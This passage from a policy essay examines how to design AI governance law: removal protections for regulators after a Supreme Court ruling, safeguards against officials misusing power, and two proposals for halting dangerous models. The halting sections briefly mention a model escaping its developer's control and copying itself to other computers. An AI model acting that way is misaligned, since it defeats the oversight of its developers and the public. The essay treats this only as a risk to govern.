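Many proposals for licences and public-interest directors rely on an independent regulator. Congress used to make regulators independent by giving their leaders fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*.

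In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, and that because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he must be able to dismiss the agency's leaders at will. As examples of executive power, Roberts cited the FTC's authority to make binding rules, decide cases against companies itself and sue them in federal court.

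A federal AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to restrain a developer. Congress could still give the regulator's head a six-year term, but the president could dismiss her at any time, including for refusing him a favour.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while she challenged her dismissal. The majority thought the Federal Reserve probably belonged to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power (DLA Piper, 2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented and saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to Talking Points Memo. A new AI agency would be unlikely to qualify for the exception, which relies on the Federal Reserve's role in monetary policy and its resemblance to the country's first national banks.

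The *Slaughter* ruling leaves some room for independence. The Court suggested that bodies that only investigate and inform might not exercise executive power, so Congress could perhaps protect an AI accident investigator that publishes findings but cannot give orders. The ruling also does not apply to state regulators, because it concerns the federal Constitution's separation of powers. Whether it would apply to public-interest directors is less clear. They would work for a company, not the government, but a president might argue that anyone with a veto under a federal statute was carrying out federal law.

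### The case for public control

Roberts also argued for presidential control because voters then know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Voters cannot dismiss Anthropic's trustees or Meta's founder.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) makes a similar argument about AI companies. He praises Anthropic for resisting the Defense Department, but thinks the question of whether AI may choose bombing targets should be settled by legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He also doubts that a company's values are a good substitute for the public's. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model, and their list overlapped with the company's own by only about half.

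OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. But under its plan, a federal evaluator could test models and recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Officials would then be unable to offer approval in exchange for favors, but the executives whom the rules are supposed to restrain would still decide whether to release a model.

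The state can still intervene in AI companies if no governance law is passed. The Council on Foreign Relations argued after the June order that, without a legal framework for AI, the government has to improvise with export controls and supply-chain labels. A statute with clear limits could therefore leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now. It could also restrain founders, whom the improvised measures mostly do not cover.

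An elected legislature has the best claim to write general rules for all frontier developers. An official who privately asks one company for a favour does not share that claim, since voters cannot judge a decision they never hear about. The law should let elected governments set the rules but make it hard for any one official to bargain over how those rules apply.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How officials might get around it |
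|---|---|---|
| Appointments split among several bodies | Filling a committee with allies | Win over enough of the bodies |
| A short list of grounds | Refusing approval out of spite | Stretch a vague ground such as national security |
| Fixed terms | Replacing someone who refuses a favour | Dismiss the person early, if the law allows it |
| Publication | Secret orders and side deals | Classify the reasons or make a telephone call |
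| Expiry dates | Keeping emergency powers after the emergency | Renew them routinely |
| Court orders | Acting on weak evidence | Rely on judges' reluctance to question security claims |

Splitting appointments helps less if one of the bodies is a federal regulator. On the three-member safety committee proposed earlier, a regulator, a scientific academy and the employees choose one member each, and removing a model's safeguards takes two votes. If a president had an independent 30 per cent chance of winning over each member, his chance of getting at least two would be

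3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 22 per cent.

If he already controlled the regulator's choice, he would need only one of the other two, and his chance would rise to

1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent.

For government requests, the statute could instead require the consent of both members the regulator did not choose. That would reduce the government's chance of success to 0.3², or 9 per cent, though it might improve that chance by threatening the academy's funding.

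Requiring a court order is probably the strongest of these safeguards at the federal level, because the president cannot dismiss federal judges. It also forces officials to make a formal decision and defend it. But the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic shows that judges may accept a department's fears about what a company might do. Vague grounds make this more likely, so the requirement works best with a short list of specific grounds.

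The law can also limit what officials gain from their power. An official who can choose the chief executive or demand a copy of the model might use it against a political opponent, but one who can only halt the model cannot. A power to halt still gives officials leverage in a bargain, as it did in June. The law should therefore require the agency to name the danger in its order and to lift the order, without adding other conditions, once the developer has removed that danger.

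### Two proposals for stopping a dangerous model

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would restrict the government's power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. California is considering a broader power. According to Random Lengths News, recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

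| | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act | Only the US Commerce Department | The state |
| When | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | In an emergency |
| Source of the danger | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | No list in the announcement |
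| A judge's role | A federal judge in Washington must order the halt | None mentioned in the announcement |

To stop Fable 5 under Anthropic's bill, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that the flaw created a near-term danger of the required size, instead of just sending a letter. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, but so does anyone who worries that a president might use shutdowns to punish critics.

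The bill would do much less against a president who protected a friendly developer. The Commerce Department answers to him, and he could tell it not to go to court. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Neither the bill's list of dangers nor the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes capture.

California's approach could deal with dangers nobody thought to list, and a state can act when the federal government won't. But "emergency" is vague, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successors would decide what it means. The legislature has not yet enacted the recommendations and could still add a definition and a role for the courts.

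Speed is the best argument for letting officials act before a judge does. A model that is copying itself to other computers could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. But federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so requiring a court order may cause less delay than it seems to. A compromise would let an agency halt a model on listed grounds if it published the order at once. The halt would expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

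The order should never require the developer to hand over the model. If officials could demand the weights for safekeeping in an emergency, they would get the kind of private copy that the law was meant to keep from the founder.
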